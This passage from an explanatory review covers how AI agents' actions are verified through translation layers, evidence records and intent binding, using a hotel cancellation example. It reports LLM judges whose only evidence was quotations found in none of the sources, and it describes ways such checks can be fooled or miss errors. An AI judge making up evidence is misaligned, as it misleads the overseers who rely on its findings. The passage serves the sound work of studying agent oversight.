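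A limited search found no study that measures how often verifiers agree when they read results through a translation layer in health records, payments, mainframes or software operated through its screens. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents on health records already in FHIR format with standard codes, so it can't show what goes wrong when someone converts an older hospital's records. *FHIR-AgentBench* compares an LLM judge with human labels on 500 samples, but only to check how the judge scores answers. Sharma scores an agent's payment decisions in a simulation.

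### Proposals for shared meaning

In *Beyond Message Passing*, Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) divide communication between agents and other software into three layers: delivering a message, agreeing on its format, and agreeing on what it means (the semantic layer). They compared 18 protocols and found that most support delivery and format much better than meaning. By their reading of the specifications, MCP has little or no support for clarifying a request, keeping a shared context or verifying a result.

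In the semantic layer they describe, a translator converts field names, units, time zones and identifiers, and records which rule it used. If a conversion is ambiguous or would lose information, the translator requests clarification or refers the case to a person. Under this rule, the hotel's layer could not silently turn CP into "cancelled". A program could find that fault by looking for two codes with the same translation. But if a code has a unique but wrong translation, someone who knows the old system has to spot it.

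Evaluation tools can also use the same word for different things. One might report "cancelled" when the agent submits a request, and another only when the booking is gone. *EIO-Agents* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a common record that links each decision to a claim and each claim to its evidence. Whoever writes the adapter for a tool must declare what the tool's output means, because the system doesn't infer it.

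Under EIO-Agents' rules, only code or a person can prove a claim, and they must cite evidence that can show what the agent did. Agreement among LLM judges never counts as proof. In three example evaluations, none of the judges' 47 findings was "proven", but this follows from the rule and doesn't show how many were correct. There is some reason for the caution, because in 70 other decisions the judges' only evidence was a quotation that appeared in none of the sources.

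The format can't correct a wrong declaration. If the adapter's author declares that the translated word "cancelled" shows that a booking is cancelled, a code check could mark the hotel's error as proven. There is also little evidence yet that the format works across different tools. Bousetouane's company maintains it, and the example from a second evaluation tool is fictional.

Wu and colleagues address the earlier part of the chain, between the instruction and the operation. Their method, which they call intent binding, starts with a structured statement of what the user authorised and checks that each proposed action stays within it. In their example, a user authorises a transfer of up to 10,000 units of a digital currency to Alice, so the check allows a transfer of 7,500 to Alice but rejects any transfer to Bob. For the hotel, the statement could contain Friday's booking number and a maximum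 fee of zero, so the check would reject a cancellation that costs 80 euros.

The programs gave the expected result in all 34 fixed test cases, which covered intent, policies and evidence, and in 15 further checks of problems such as expired or revoked permission. All these tests start with a structured statement that the programs treat as correct. If a model misreads the traveller's request and enters Saturday's booking number in the statement, the proposed cancellation will match it, and the hotel will cancel the wrong night.
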